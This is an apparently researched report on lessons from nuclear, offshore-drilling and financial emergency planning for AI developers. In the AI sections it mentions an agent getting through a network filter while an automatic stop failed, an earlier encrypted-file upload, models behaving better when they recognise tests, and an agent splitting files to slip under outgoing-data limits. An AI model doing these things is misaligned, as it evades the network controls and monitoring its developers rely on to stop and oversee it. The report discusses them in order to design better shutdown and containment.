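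Some of TEPCO's preparations proved essential at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, the company had stationed fire engines at its sites and, in 2010, opened an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi. Both measures came from studying the 2007 failure, which had exposed weaknesses that the annual drills had not.

Backups can also fail together. The federal design criteria for American reactors, in eCFR, call for power supplies that still work after any single failure. Several failures with one cause count as a single failure, so a flood that disables every generator should count as one, but designers have to anticipate the flood. The criteria also state that requirements for simultaneous, non-random failures in protection and shutdown systems remain incomplete.

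### FLEX

The American response to Fukushima was FLEX, a set of portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, with procedures for using them. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare for losing all AC power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site at once, without tying the loss to a particular flood or earthquake. Planners start from the functions the plant has lost and work out how to replace them.

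The response has three phases. The plant first relies on installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. Staff then connect the portable equipment. Each site generally keeps one more set of it than it has reactors. If the emergency continues, national depots in Memphis and Phoenix send more, which is meant to arrive within 24 hours. Standard connectors let one plant use another's pump.

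FLEX is the most useful idea in nuclear planning for anyone who can't list every way a system might fail. But it only works if the storage building survives the disaster and people can move and connect the equipment before the batteries run down, perhaps in the dark and over damaged roads. In 2019, the NRC's commissioners voted three to two to drop a proposed requirement for plants to protect against the latest estimates of flood and earthquake hazards. This weakened the rule on flood protection, which had failed at Fukushima.

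No accident in the United States has tested FLEX as a whole. The case for it rests on engineering, drills and the strong suspicion that a few working pumps and generators, with crews trained to connect them, would have made a large difference at Fukushima.

### Who should leave, and how far

American rules normally set two zones around a plant. Within about 10 miles, authorities prepare to protect people from a passing radioactive cloud, and within about 50 miles they prepare to keep people from consuming contaminated food and water. In the inner zone, officials can immediately order actions they have chosen in advance. They can also act beyond that zone if an accident is worse than expected.

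Some critics consider the inner zone, where the NRC requires evacuation plans, too small at 10 miles. During the Fukushima accident, the NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay at least 50 miles away. Wind and rain also carried heavy contamination to Iitate, a village about 25 miles from the plant. In 2012 campaigners asked the NRC to extend the inner zone to 25 miles, and it refused. The departure of 40 percent of people from the area around Three Mile Island also weakens the NRC's case, because people leaving from outside the zone may fill the roads that those inside it need.

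Other critics argue that evacuations can kill more people than they save. Dozens of hospital and nursing-home patients died during or soon after the hurried evacuation around Fukushima. Local authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the disaster's aftermath, including the strain of long displacement, while Japan's government has attributed one death, a plant worker's, to radiation. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of evacuating, since radiation doses were low partly because people left. But it is still a strong argument against hurriedly moving frail patients who could shelter where they are, at least for a time.

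The NRC received a petition for a rule requiring that protective actions be likely to do more good than harm, counting the harm from the actions themselves. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* reports that the NRC will consider such a rule and acknowledges studies linking prolonged displacement to excess deaths among vulnerable people.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed smaller zones. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would generally set the inner zone at between two and 10 miles. For reactors with less than 300 megawatts of thermal power, roughly a tenth of a large reactor's, the zone could end at the site boundary. The fixed 50-mile zone would disappear, though plants would still have to plan for contaminated food and water. The NRC argues that later research has shown that the 1978 analysis behind the 10-mile zone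 was cautious, and that an automatic response "could do more harm than benefit" where officials have time to judge the actual danger.

The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) gave small reactors an alternative to the older rules. The eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors* lists the requirements. Instead of following all 16 standards, the operator has to show in drills that its team can classify an emergency, take command, communicate, assess radiation and repair faults. The operator also sets performance objectives every quarter and keeps two years of results. The July proposal would extend this option to all reactors.

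An analysis of possible accidents determines the size of the zone. One test is whether someone could receive more than one rem of radiation over 96 hours, about as much as three years of natural background exposure in the United States. If the zone stays within the site, local emergency services don't have to take part in radiation drills (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Provides Emergency Preparedness Flexibility for SMRs and Advanced Reactors*, 2023). This is sensible if the analysis is right, but an error could mean that the responding fire crew may never have practised for a radiation accident.

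The smaller zones have decent technical support, but parts of the July proposal are harder to defend. It would end the requirement that people not directly responsible for the emergency programme review all of it, on the grounds that the NRC's own inspections make this redundant. The NRC is also narrowing another outside check through a November 2026 rule that excludes off-site emergency preparedness from its expert safety committee's reviews, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first. As of September, the NRC expected to publish the final version of its July proposal on February 26, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

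### What an AI developer could copy

The emergency classes would transfer well to AI developers. A developer could treat its network isolation, its monitoring and its ability to stop a run as three barriers, and set the class by how many have failed. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent got through the network filter and the automatic stop failed, so two of the three barriers had failed. That would have been the second-highest class on a nuclear-style scale, regardless of what the agent did next. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than its earlier ones.

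The two time limits would also work for AI developers. OpenAI's rule gives staff 30 minutes to pause an activity, the same time a nuclear plant has to declare an emergency and notify outsiders. A developer needs one limit for pausing and another for notifying, because staff who are busy stopping a model may forget to call the company whose servers it has entered. Plants also notify outsiders before they understand the cause. A developer that did the same would avoid the delay that occurred when OpenAI distinguished security incidents from research findings.

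A developer could follow FLEX in preparing for lost functions. It might assume that the usual console no longer stops a model, that the monitoring is unreliable or that the model can read the staff chat, and prepare a substitute for each. Some substitutes are easy to prepare, such as a printed list of telephone numbers, while a separate way to cut power to a cluster would take more work. Reactor designers have to provide two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction, based on different principles, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. New plants must complete an exercise before they load fuel, and a developer could rehearse a shutdown before it starts a large training run.

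The action levels themselves would be much harder to copy. Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor will produce hours after shutdown and roughly how long its water will last, but nobody can calculate what a model will attempt after escaping a sandbox. Even for radiation, the NRC says that its calculated results at lower doses can vary by kilometres. A developer's first thresholds will therefore be partly guesses, which it should expect to revise after each incident. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas a drill doesn't change how a reactor behaves.

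Planning zones depend on geography. Radiation generally weakens with distance, and a plant's neighbours stay where they are, so officials can estimate how long an evacuation would take. A stolen model is just as dangerous on another continent. The nearest equivalent to a zone would be a list of the organisations whose systems a model can reach or that depend on it, and that list could change in a day. Developers have one advantage over plant operators. A model needs no cooling once every copy has stopped, whereas the fuel in Fukushima's reactors kept producing heat after shutdown and melted.

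The NRC can also refuse to license a new nuclear plant if its emergency plan is inadequate, and the owner may lose billions of dollars. The American AI laws now in force require developers to publish their approach to incidents, but developers may train and release models before any agency has found that the approach would work.

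## BP's oil spill plan and the Deepwater Horizon blowout

A regulator's approval is only as reliable as the checking behind it. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that then oversaw offshore drilling, approved BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which the company had revised in June 2009. On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf blew out. The company had no quick way to stop it, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

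### What the plan promised

BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) is almost 600 pages long and opens with a quick guide for whoever is in charge when oil escapes. The guide has a reporting form, a pager number and a table for estimating the volume of a slick from its colour and area. A silvery film indicates about 50 gallons per square mile. These instructions are sensible for a modest spill that a helicopter crew can see.

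Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) pointed out that BP's planning scenario for a blowout at an exploratory well assumed a spill of up to 250,000 barrels a day. That is at least four times the rate at which oil later escaped. Environmental Defense Fund (2010) found a much lower figure in the same appendix, a total of 177,400 barrels for sites more than 10 miles offshore, which the real well exceeded in about three days.

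The larger scenario would have been a good basis for planning if BP had been realistic about how much oil it could recover. But BP claimed in the plan that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day, according to IADC's *BP's Role*, an extract from the national commission's report on the spill. The claimed capacity was eight or nine times the actual flow, yet the contractors were soon overwhelmed.

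The plan listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them live there. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reports that the plan also named a professor who had died in 2005 as a wildlife expert, and gave phone numbers that no longer worked for offices that help stranded marine mammals in Louisiana and Florida. One web link led to a Japanese shopping site, according to Mother Jones (2010).

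The plan's mention of walruses did no harm, but it suggests that nobody at BP or the MMS had read the plan closely. The plan also had a much more serious omission. In *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, PEER, a group that represents public employees, reported that it found no information in the plan about how to cope with a deepwater blowout.

The MMS needed no expertise to check the plan's telephone numbers, but it may not have been able to judge the recovery claim even if it had read the plan carefully. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, reports that an MMS employee later estimated that BP and the rest of the industry had ten times the agency's expertise.

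### Eighty-seven days

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while finishing Macondo, an exploratory well under 5,000 feet of water, killing eleven people. The last safeguard was the blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of closing devices on top of the well. The blind shear ram, the only one of these devices that could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well completely, failed to do so.

BP and Transocean, the rig's operator, sent down remotely operated vehicles to close the blowout preventer. The companies waited about 20 hours to begin, partly because of the fire and partly because BP feared that sealing the well would force oil sideways into the surrounding rock. On April 23 the Coast Guard admiral in charge said that the preventer seemed to have worked. That afternoon the vehicles found oil leaking from the broken pipe that had connected the well to the rig.

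The next attempts went wrong because Transocean had changed the preventer's plumbing without properly recording the change. A control panel that engineers were using to close one ram was operating another, which was only for tests and could not stop the flow. Nobody noticed for nearly ten days. BP's leader on the preventer wrote that he had "lost all faith in this BOP stack plumbing". Meanwhile, oil and sand were wearing down the parts, which made the preventer harder to close. BP gave up trying to close it in early May.

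The only other proven method was a relief well, a second well that meets the first underground and lets engineers plug it. BP started drilling one on May 2 and expected it to take about 100 days. It started a backup on May 17 because the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, had insisted on one.

BP had to adapt or invent any faster way to control the spill. It spent freely, and one contractor recalled that if a team could not jump the queue at a machine shop, BP bought the shop. A large dome meant to collect the oil failed. So did a "top kill", in which engineers pumped heavy drilling mud into the well to push the oil back down, as UT Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters* (2013) recounts. Top kills had worked on shallower wells, but according to Scientific American's *How Science Stopped BP's Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill*, more than 50,000 barrels a day were coming up at Macondo, enough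 to blow the mud back out, and BP may not have known this.

Bud's Offshore Energy, an industry blog, disputes that account. It argues that the top kill would probably have succeeded on May 28, ending the blowout 48 days sooner, if the energy secretary, Steven Chu, had not stopped it over the objections of BP's engineers. The blog's evidence is that the well later withstood closure. But officials didn't know in May that it would, and the blog accepts that their worry about fractured rock was reasonable.

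A capping stack is a set of valves that engineers lower onto a leaking well and then close. It was a leading candidate from early on, according to Petroleum News' *The science behind Macondo well capping*, but engineers held it back because of the same fear that rising pressure would break open the sea floor. They closed the stack on July 15, and it held the oil still. BP could then pump in mud at much lower rates, and by the night of August 3 this had worked.

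Federal scientists estimated that 53,000 to 62,000 barrels of oil escaped each day, nearly five million in all, according to MIT Sloan (2024). BP did impressive engineering in less than three months, but it could have done much of that work before drilling the well.

### Caps built in advance

After the spill, the Interior Department required companies drilling in deep water to have containment equipment, such as capping stacks, available in advance. A capping stack, like the portable pumps in the nuclear industry's FLEX programme, is useful whatever caused the failure.

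A capping stack weighs about 100 tons, and most companies will never need one, so they share. By 2013 the not-for-profit Marine Well Containment Company had ten members and had invested more than $1 billion in its system, according to the trade magazine E&P. A second consortium, Helix, also gives drillers access by contract. This solves the economic problem Mengesha sees in AI, because a driller that must have access to the equipment before it may drill can't leave its competitors to pay for readiness.

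The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which now regulates offshore safety, held the first full-scale deployment drill in July 2012. The company had to take a stack from shore and attach it to a simulated wellhead under about 7,000 feet of water. This took four days and 19 hours, according to BSEE's *Deepwater Containment Drill Update, July 29, 2012* (2012), and the stack then passed a pressure test. BSEE called the drill unannounced, but only the date was a surprise. Salazar had said publicly that the drill would take place that summer, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Directs Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise*.

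In May 2023 BSEE called two more unannounced drills, at sites 70 to 140 miles offshore and under about 6,000 feet of water. Beacon Offshore Energy finished in three days and 16 hours and Chevron in four days and 14 hours, including pressure tests. BSEE (2023) explained that it held the drills because experienced staff in industry and government had left since 2012 and the consortia had changed their equipment and procedures. These reasons also support holding such drills more often than once a decade. The exercises described in BSEE's *Testing readiness* (2026) involved equipment for monitoring dispersants, the chemicals that break up oil slicks.

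At Macondo's flow rate, a well capped after five days would have released about 300,000 barrels of oil, roughly 6 percent of what actually escaped. That is still more than the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled in Alaska in 1989.

The drills also leave out some of the hardest parts. The simulated wellhead had no oil rushing out of it and no wrecked rig nearby, and nobody had to judge whether closing the valves might rupture the sea floor. In 2010, concern about a rupture delayed engineers even when they had a device. The drills are good evidence that companies can deliver and attach a stack within a week, but weaker evidence that they would be willing to close it.

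### Clarke's fantasy documents

Eleven years before the blowout, the sociologist Lee Clarke described plans like BP's in *Mission Improbable* (1999). The idea came from his research in Alaska after the Exxon Valdez spill. In the library at Valdez, the town where the Alaskan oil pipeline ends, he found a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Clarke recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that the oil industry's own documents claimed it could handle a spill of 8.4 million gallons.

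The industry calculated that of every 4,000 barrels spilled, 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimming boats would collect 1,000, and another 1,000 would disperse. The remaining 1,600 would reach the shore, where workers would recover 1,500. According to Clarke, no response on open water had ever recovered even 20 percent of a spill.

He calls such plans fantasy documents. An organisation that wants to run a dangerous operation has to convince others that it could handle a disaster, even if nobody has ever handled one like it. Its planners therefore borrow from something familiar. In Alaska, planners applied assumptions that suited small spills in sheltered water to a huge one. Electric companies similarly based plans for nuclear accidents on their experience with storms. The borrowed figures make an unknown danger look like a calculated and acceptable risk.

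Reviewing the book, Guillén (2001) stresses Clarke's point that regulators, courts, local governments, consultants and protesters all help to produce these documents. They don't need to conspire, because each of them wants a plan to exist or wants to fight over one. In one odd example, the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war set out who would replace dead managers, and members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters.

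Clarke suspected in 2010 that BP had assumed its shallow-water methods would work in deep water, though he admitted he lacked definitive details. The commission's staff later found that BP had to adapt shallow-water equipment during the spill, which fits his suspicion. Clarke also noted that a 1979 blowout in the Gulf had lasted almost ten months after the well's blowout preventer failed, so BP's planners had a precedent to study.

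A weakness of the theory is that almost any plan can look like a fantasy after it has failed. Guillén adds that Clarke wavers over whether fantasy documents are merely useless or make disasters more likely by reducing vigilance, and Guillén suspects the latter. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill did find "a false sense of security" in the industry, but attributed it to high profits and the absence of major crises. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that reports written after a disaster can be fantasies too, because officials often produce them to prove that they have done something. That is a good reason to trust the timed drills more than any list of reforms.

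Defenders of planning can reply, with some justification, that even a weak plan creates contacts and habits. The American response system set up in 1990 had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year, according to a Coast Guard review of the BP spill. In early May 2010 BP gathered at least 35 people for advice, including competitors and all four of the world's specialist well-control companies.

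But these relationships probably owed more to everyday work than to the document. If a plan's phone numbers don't work, it doesn't even supply contacts. The reply is strongest for plans that people use regularly, but by definition they have rarely or never dealt with a severe failure. Clarke doesn't reject planning, and describes disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm.

### Testing a plan before the disaster

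According to IADC's *Oil Spill Response and Containment*, the national commission wanted companies to assess their capabilities realistically, including their ability to contain a well. It also called for full-scale drills with people and equipment. BP's experience suggests five more specific questions that an outsider could ask about any emergency plan.

| Question | BP's 2009 plan | Capping stacks since 2012 |
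|---|---|---|
| Has anyone achieved the promised result in similar conditions? | No, the recovery figure was far beyond what contractors could do | Partly, in deep water but without flowing oil |
| What will staff do if the last safeguard fails? | Drill a relief well for about 100 days | Attach a stack within about five days |
| Do the people and equipment exist as described? | The plan named a dead expert and disconnected numbers | Inspectors observe pressure tests every year |
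| Has an outsider timed the response without warning? | BP had no tested quick method to time | Yes, BSEE did so in 2023 |
| Must work stop if the preparations are inadequate? | The MMS approved the plan anyway | Deepwater drillers need access to containment equipment |

The same questions apply to the requirement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that the company halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

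The passage is strongest on the last question because OpenAI acted on it in the case of Astra. A purely reassuring document would not have required the company to give anything up.

It does worse on the others. The instruction has no time limit, does not name the person on shift who carries it out, and requires no drill. It also provides no backup if the first method fails, as the automatic stop failed on September 20. OpenAI has filled some of these gaps elsewhere, with its 30-minute rule and its Control Room, so its overall preparations are better than those in this passage.

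BP's plan promised a specific number of barrels, and the blowout proved it wrong. OpenAI's passage has nearly the opposite fault. It can't be proved wrong in the same way, because a halt that took two days would satisfy its wording as well as one that took two minutes. OpenAI could fix this by stating that the shift leader will stop every copy of the model within ten minutes, and will cut power to the cluster if the usual controls fail. An outside evaluator could then time the shutdown in an unannounced test at night.

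## Finance's plans for runaway trading and failing banks

On August 1, 2012, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital began placing orders by mistake, and the firm had no rule for when to stop it. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the software and lost more than $460 million. Regulators try to prevent such losses with automatic limits on trading. They also require large banks to write living wills, plans for closing a bank without causing other banks to fail. An AI developer may need equivalents of both, because it has to be able to stop a runaway model quickly, and somebody has to keep its models secure if the company fails.

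### Knight's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reported in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that Knight updated the router in late July for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Engineers intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. They reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

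A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On the eighth server, the reused setting still started Power Peg. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so it now kept trading after the order was filled.

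The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders set off millions of orders from Knight. It made four million trades in 154 stocks, with net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10 percent.

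Senior staff saw a large position building in an internal account when the market opened. At their average pace, the trades would have exceeded the account's $2 million limit in about a second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also collected positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

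Engineers therefore searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to an earlier version is often a cautious first step, but here the earlier version contained the fault.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that its engineers had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. This is the most useful finding for an AI developer. Staff could have disconnected the router without understanding Power Peg. Knight would have lost some business that morning, but a written instruction would have let staff accept that loss before they knew the cause of the malfunction. OpenAI's staff needed a similar instruction when their automatic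 stop failed in September 2026.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a disaster recovery test in the live market. Knight corrected that system without asking whether others could also send out bad orders. Its compliance review was also narrow, as staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

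### Limits that act before anyone understands the fault

Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of accident. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that stop an order from reaching the market if it would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

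Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses exceeded a limit. If the firm had connected a limit of, say, $100 million to the router, the router would have stopped after about 40 seconds at the average pace of August 1.

Exchanges add their own halts. Under US rules introduced in 2013, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close pauses trading across the market for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent triggers a second 15-minute pause, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Separate price bands can pause trading in a single stock for five minutes. The market-wide halt would probably not have stopped Knight, because it was buying and selling similar amounts and so was unlikely to move the whole index in one direction. Halts in single stocks might have interrupted some of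 the largest price swings, but the router could have continued trading everything else.

All these limits rely on certain features of financial markets. Trouble shows up almost at once in a price or a sum of money, and a threshold set beforehand can distinguish it from an ordinary busy day. Orders pass through a few points where a computer can block them. A short pause usually does little damage, although it leaves a firm like Knight holding whatever it has already bought.

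A developer can count some things in the same way, such as the data leaving its network, the accounts its agents create or the computing power they use. A limit on outgoing data could have interrupted the upload of the encrypted file in the earlier example. But an AI agent, unlike Knight's program, might try to evade the limit by splitting a file into pieces small enough to pass. Such limits, like the circuit breakers Gruetzemacher proposes, therefore work better against runaway activity than against a model that adapts.

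### What a bank's living will contains

The losses left Knight short of capital, and it merged with the trading company GETCO the following July. The United States has a routine for ordinary bank failures. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, takes over a bank on Friday evening and reopens its business on Monday morning. The agency has a lot of experience with this, since more than 3,500 American banks have failed since 1933.

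In 2008 the US government rescued several of the largest banks because it feared the consequences of letting them fail. Congress responded in 2010 by requiring large financial institutions to plan for their own bankruptcy. These plans are known as "living wills", a name that *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) traces to a 2009 speech by Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, who said that making a will should be part of good housekeeping for banks.

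A bank's living will identifies the services that others cannot do without, such as payments and access to deposits, and the staff, software and contracts those services depend on. It also divides the bank into units that could survive separately or be sold. In one common strategy, only the parent company goes through the failure process while its subsidiaries stay open.

The plan also needs money that is still available after the bank has made large losses. Much of this comes from bonds that the authorities can cancel or convert into shares, a step known as bail-in. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and owes $85 billion to depositors and $10 billion to holders of such bonds. The remaining $5 billion belongs to its shareholders. If the bank loses $7 billion, its assets fall to $93 billion, $2 billion less than it owes. The authorities wipe out the shareholders and convert the bonds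 into new shares. Depositors lose nothing, because the bank now owes only their $85 billion and has $93 billion in assets. The former bondholders own the bank and its $8 billion in capital.

Conversion does not provide cash, so the bank must also be able to borrow while it regains customers' confidence. It needs a plan to keep essential staff too, because they may leave just when the authorities need them most.

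Finally, somebody has to decide when to begin. US law generally requires regulators to close a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets. Tangible equity is roughly the shareholders' money minus intangible assets such as goodwill. The largest banks also set their own triggers, which are levels of capital and cash at which the board has to meet, move money to subsidiaries or file for bankruptcy. A bank should reach the bankruptcy trigger while it can still pay for an orderly closure.

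### The test of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets and served mainly technology companies and their investors. Many of these customers had deposits far above the FDIC's insurance limit. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on a sale of securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of March 10, when regulators closed the bank. These figures come from *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

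SVB had filed its first resolution plan in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it. The plan would have been of limited help anyway, because the bank had not prepared properly to borrow. It had not tested its access to the Federal Reserve's standing loan facility in 2022 and did not have the right collateral or procedures in place when it needed the money. A test loan would have been an easy way to find this out.

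The FDIC at first fully protected only insured deposits and promised uninsured depositors part of their money within a week. By Sunday, March 12, US authorities feared that runs would spread, so they used an exception in the law to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed that day. Signature had no resolution plan because its first was not due until June. The Federal Reserve also created a new lending programme for other banks.

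The FDIC had planned some of this. Its staff had rehearsed for bridge banks, which are temporary banks that the FDIC controls, and had clearly defined roles. The FDIC put both failed banks' business into bridge banks and sold most of it within two weeks. Even so, Travis Hill, who heads the FDIC, compares a bridge bank to a "melting ice cube" in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), because depositors kept leaving and the business lost value. He adds that the FDIC took on $273 billion in borrowings from the 2023 failures, and the penalty interest alone cost roughly $1 billion.

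SVB's British subsidiary was a legally separate company, so it could be sold on its own. But it relied on its American parent for technology and systems and could not have lasted long by itself. It lost about 30 percent of its deposits within six hours on March 10. The Bank of England planned to put it into insolvency but prepared a sale at the same time, and transferred it to HSBC for £1 the following Monday. A unit that looks separable on an organisation chart may stop working when its parent does, and a developer's safety team could easily be in the same position.

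Credit Suisse is the more troubling case because Swiss regulators were ready. They had been preparing since the summer of 2022, had valued the bank twice, and had sent near-final documents to their foreign counterparts on Saturday, March 18. Under their plan, Credit Suisse would have converted more than 50 billion Swiss francs of debt into capital and reopened on Monday with a core capital ratio of about 44 percent, several times what such a bank normally holds.

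On Sunday they chose a takeover by UBS, the other big Swiss bank. The government issued an emergency decree that stopped shareholders of both banks from voting on the deal, and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of possible losses. Regulators had not actively planned for a sale of the whole bank, because they considered Credit Suisse too large and complex.

The capital trigger did not work well either. Credit Suisse's capital was still above its required level that Sunday, but the bank was running out of cash. A plan triggered only by critically low capital would have started too late.

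The FSB concludes that the international framework is sound because it gave the Swiss a workable alternative. This is partly fair, since much of the earlier preparation, including simpler company structures and better financial reporting, also helped with the takeover, and the prepared plan may have strengthened the government's position in negotiations. However, the FSB wrote its review in consultation with the authorities involved, who had an interest in finding that their own framework worked.

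Zhang's explanation is that regulators are very unlikely to try an untested tool in a panic, when a mistake could put millions of people out of work, so they return to methods that have worked before. The Swiss feared that imposing losses on bondholders would unsettle markets. Converting bonds held by American investors would also have counted as a sale of securities under US law, and the US regulator could not confirm in advance that an exemption applied. Some of the Swiss caution was reasonable, but the 13 large investors the FSB interviewed had generally expected the bondholders to take losses.

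Zhang proposes using the procedure on somewhat smaller banks first, so that regulators gain experience before the most dangerous case. A developer can gain such experience more easily than a bank regulator, because it can practise a complete shutdown on an old model with few users, as often as it likes, without waiting for anything to fail.

Zhang's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that living wills deal with one firm at a time and do little against a panic that affects the whole system. An AI developer's plan might similarly assume that a competitor will take over its customers or safety work. The plan would fail if the competitor's models had the same fault.

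### Regulators now ask for lists more than stories

Since 2023 the FDIC has moved away from long descriptions of how a failure might unfold. Hill has argued that a list of essential employees in a plan is less useful than a bank's ability to produce an accurate list on the day it fails. In April 2025 the agency stopped requiring large banks to build their plans around a bridge bank, because Hill prefers to sell a failed bank over a weekend.

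In June 2026 the FDIC proposed going further by dropping invented failure scenarios and asking banks for practical information, such as a map of their computer systems (Sullivan & Cromwell, *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule*, 2026). Only banks with more than $100 billion in assets would have to file, which would still include banks the size of SVB and Signature.

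Banks could also volunteer for a test in which they have 48 hours to supply everything a buyer would need to examine them. A bank that passes would pay less for deposit insurance. The discount is 0.005%, or $10 million a year on a base of $200 billion.

The test is better than a written promise, but banks would get at least four weeks' notice and take it only every three years. The FDIC would also stop judging whether plans are credible and end its compulsory tests of banks' capabilities. A badly prepared bank, which most needs the test, could avoid it by declining the discount.

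Separate living wills for the largest groups remain in place. In May 2026 regulators reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans from the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026). Even a workable plan may go unused, however, as the authorities' plan for Credit Suisse did.

### If an AI developer fails

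A severe AI failure could bankrupt the company responsible just when it most needs money and staff. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimated that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably make most AI startups insolvent. The largest developers have since grown and could probably survive a liability of that size. But the claims could be much larger, and a catastrophe might also drive away their customers and lenders.

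A developer could also run out of money without an accident. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that models are expensive to train and lose much of their value within months. A government order to stop could end a solvent company's income overnight while its bills continued. In each case, some work would have to go on:

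| Work that has to continue | What it needs | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the weights | Encryption keys, secure storage, security staff | A cloud company or government laboratory that has agreed beforehand |
| Monitoring models still in use | Computing power and reviewers on every shift | The developer's own staff, with pay guaranteed for a fixed period |
| Investigating a failure | Logs, a copy of the model, researchers who know it | Former safety staff working with an outside evaluator |
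| Moving critical customers | A tested fallback and current contacts | Another developer |

A bank has to keep paying out deposits, but a developer can switch off every model that nobody urgently needs. This is the easiest way to reduce the work, because a model that isn't running needs no monitoring. Its weights still need protection, which is harder in bankruptcy.

Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that in a US bankruptcy, nearly everything the company owns becomes part of an estate from which creditors hope to recover their money. The person in charge of the estate normally has a duty to get a good price for it. An AI developer's model weights may be among its most valuable assets, including the weights of a model it withdrew because it was dangerous. But the system that monitors the model may depend on licensed software and rented servers, so a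 buyer could get the model without its safeguards.

Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that licences and regulations may prevent an AI company's assets from being transferred without permission. Creditors would see this as an obstacle, but a developer could use such restrictions for safety, by writing into its agreements with cloud companies and investors that nobody may move the weights to a buyer with weaker security. A bankruptcy court might not uphold every such condition, so the developer would need legal advice long before it was in trouble. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, argue that these cases call for technical as well as legal expertise. An administrator without technical expertise might not realise that a forgotten test copy is as dangerous as the original.

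Storing a model's weights is relatively cheap. *Proof of Retention*, a forum post, puts the cost at about $10,000 per model over thirty years. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly to avoid closing off options irreversibly, according to Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation*. A preserved copy would also help investigators after a failure. But thieves could steal it, so a developer that commits to preserving weights should name who will guard them if the company no longer exists. Deletion may be better for a model that is too dangerous to guard reliably.

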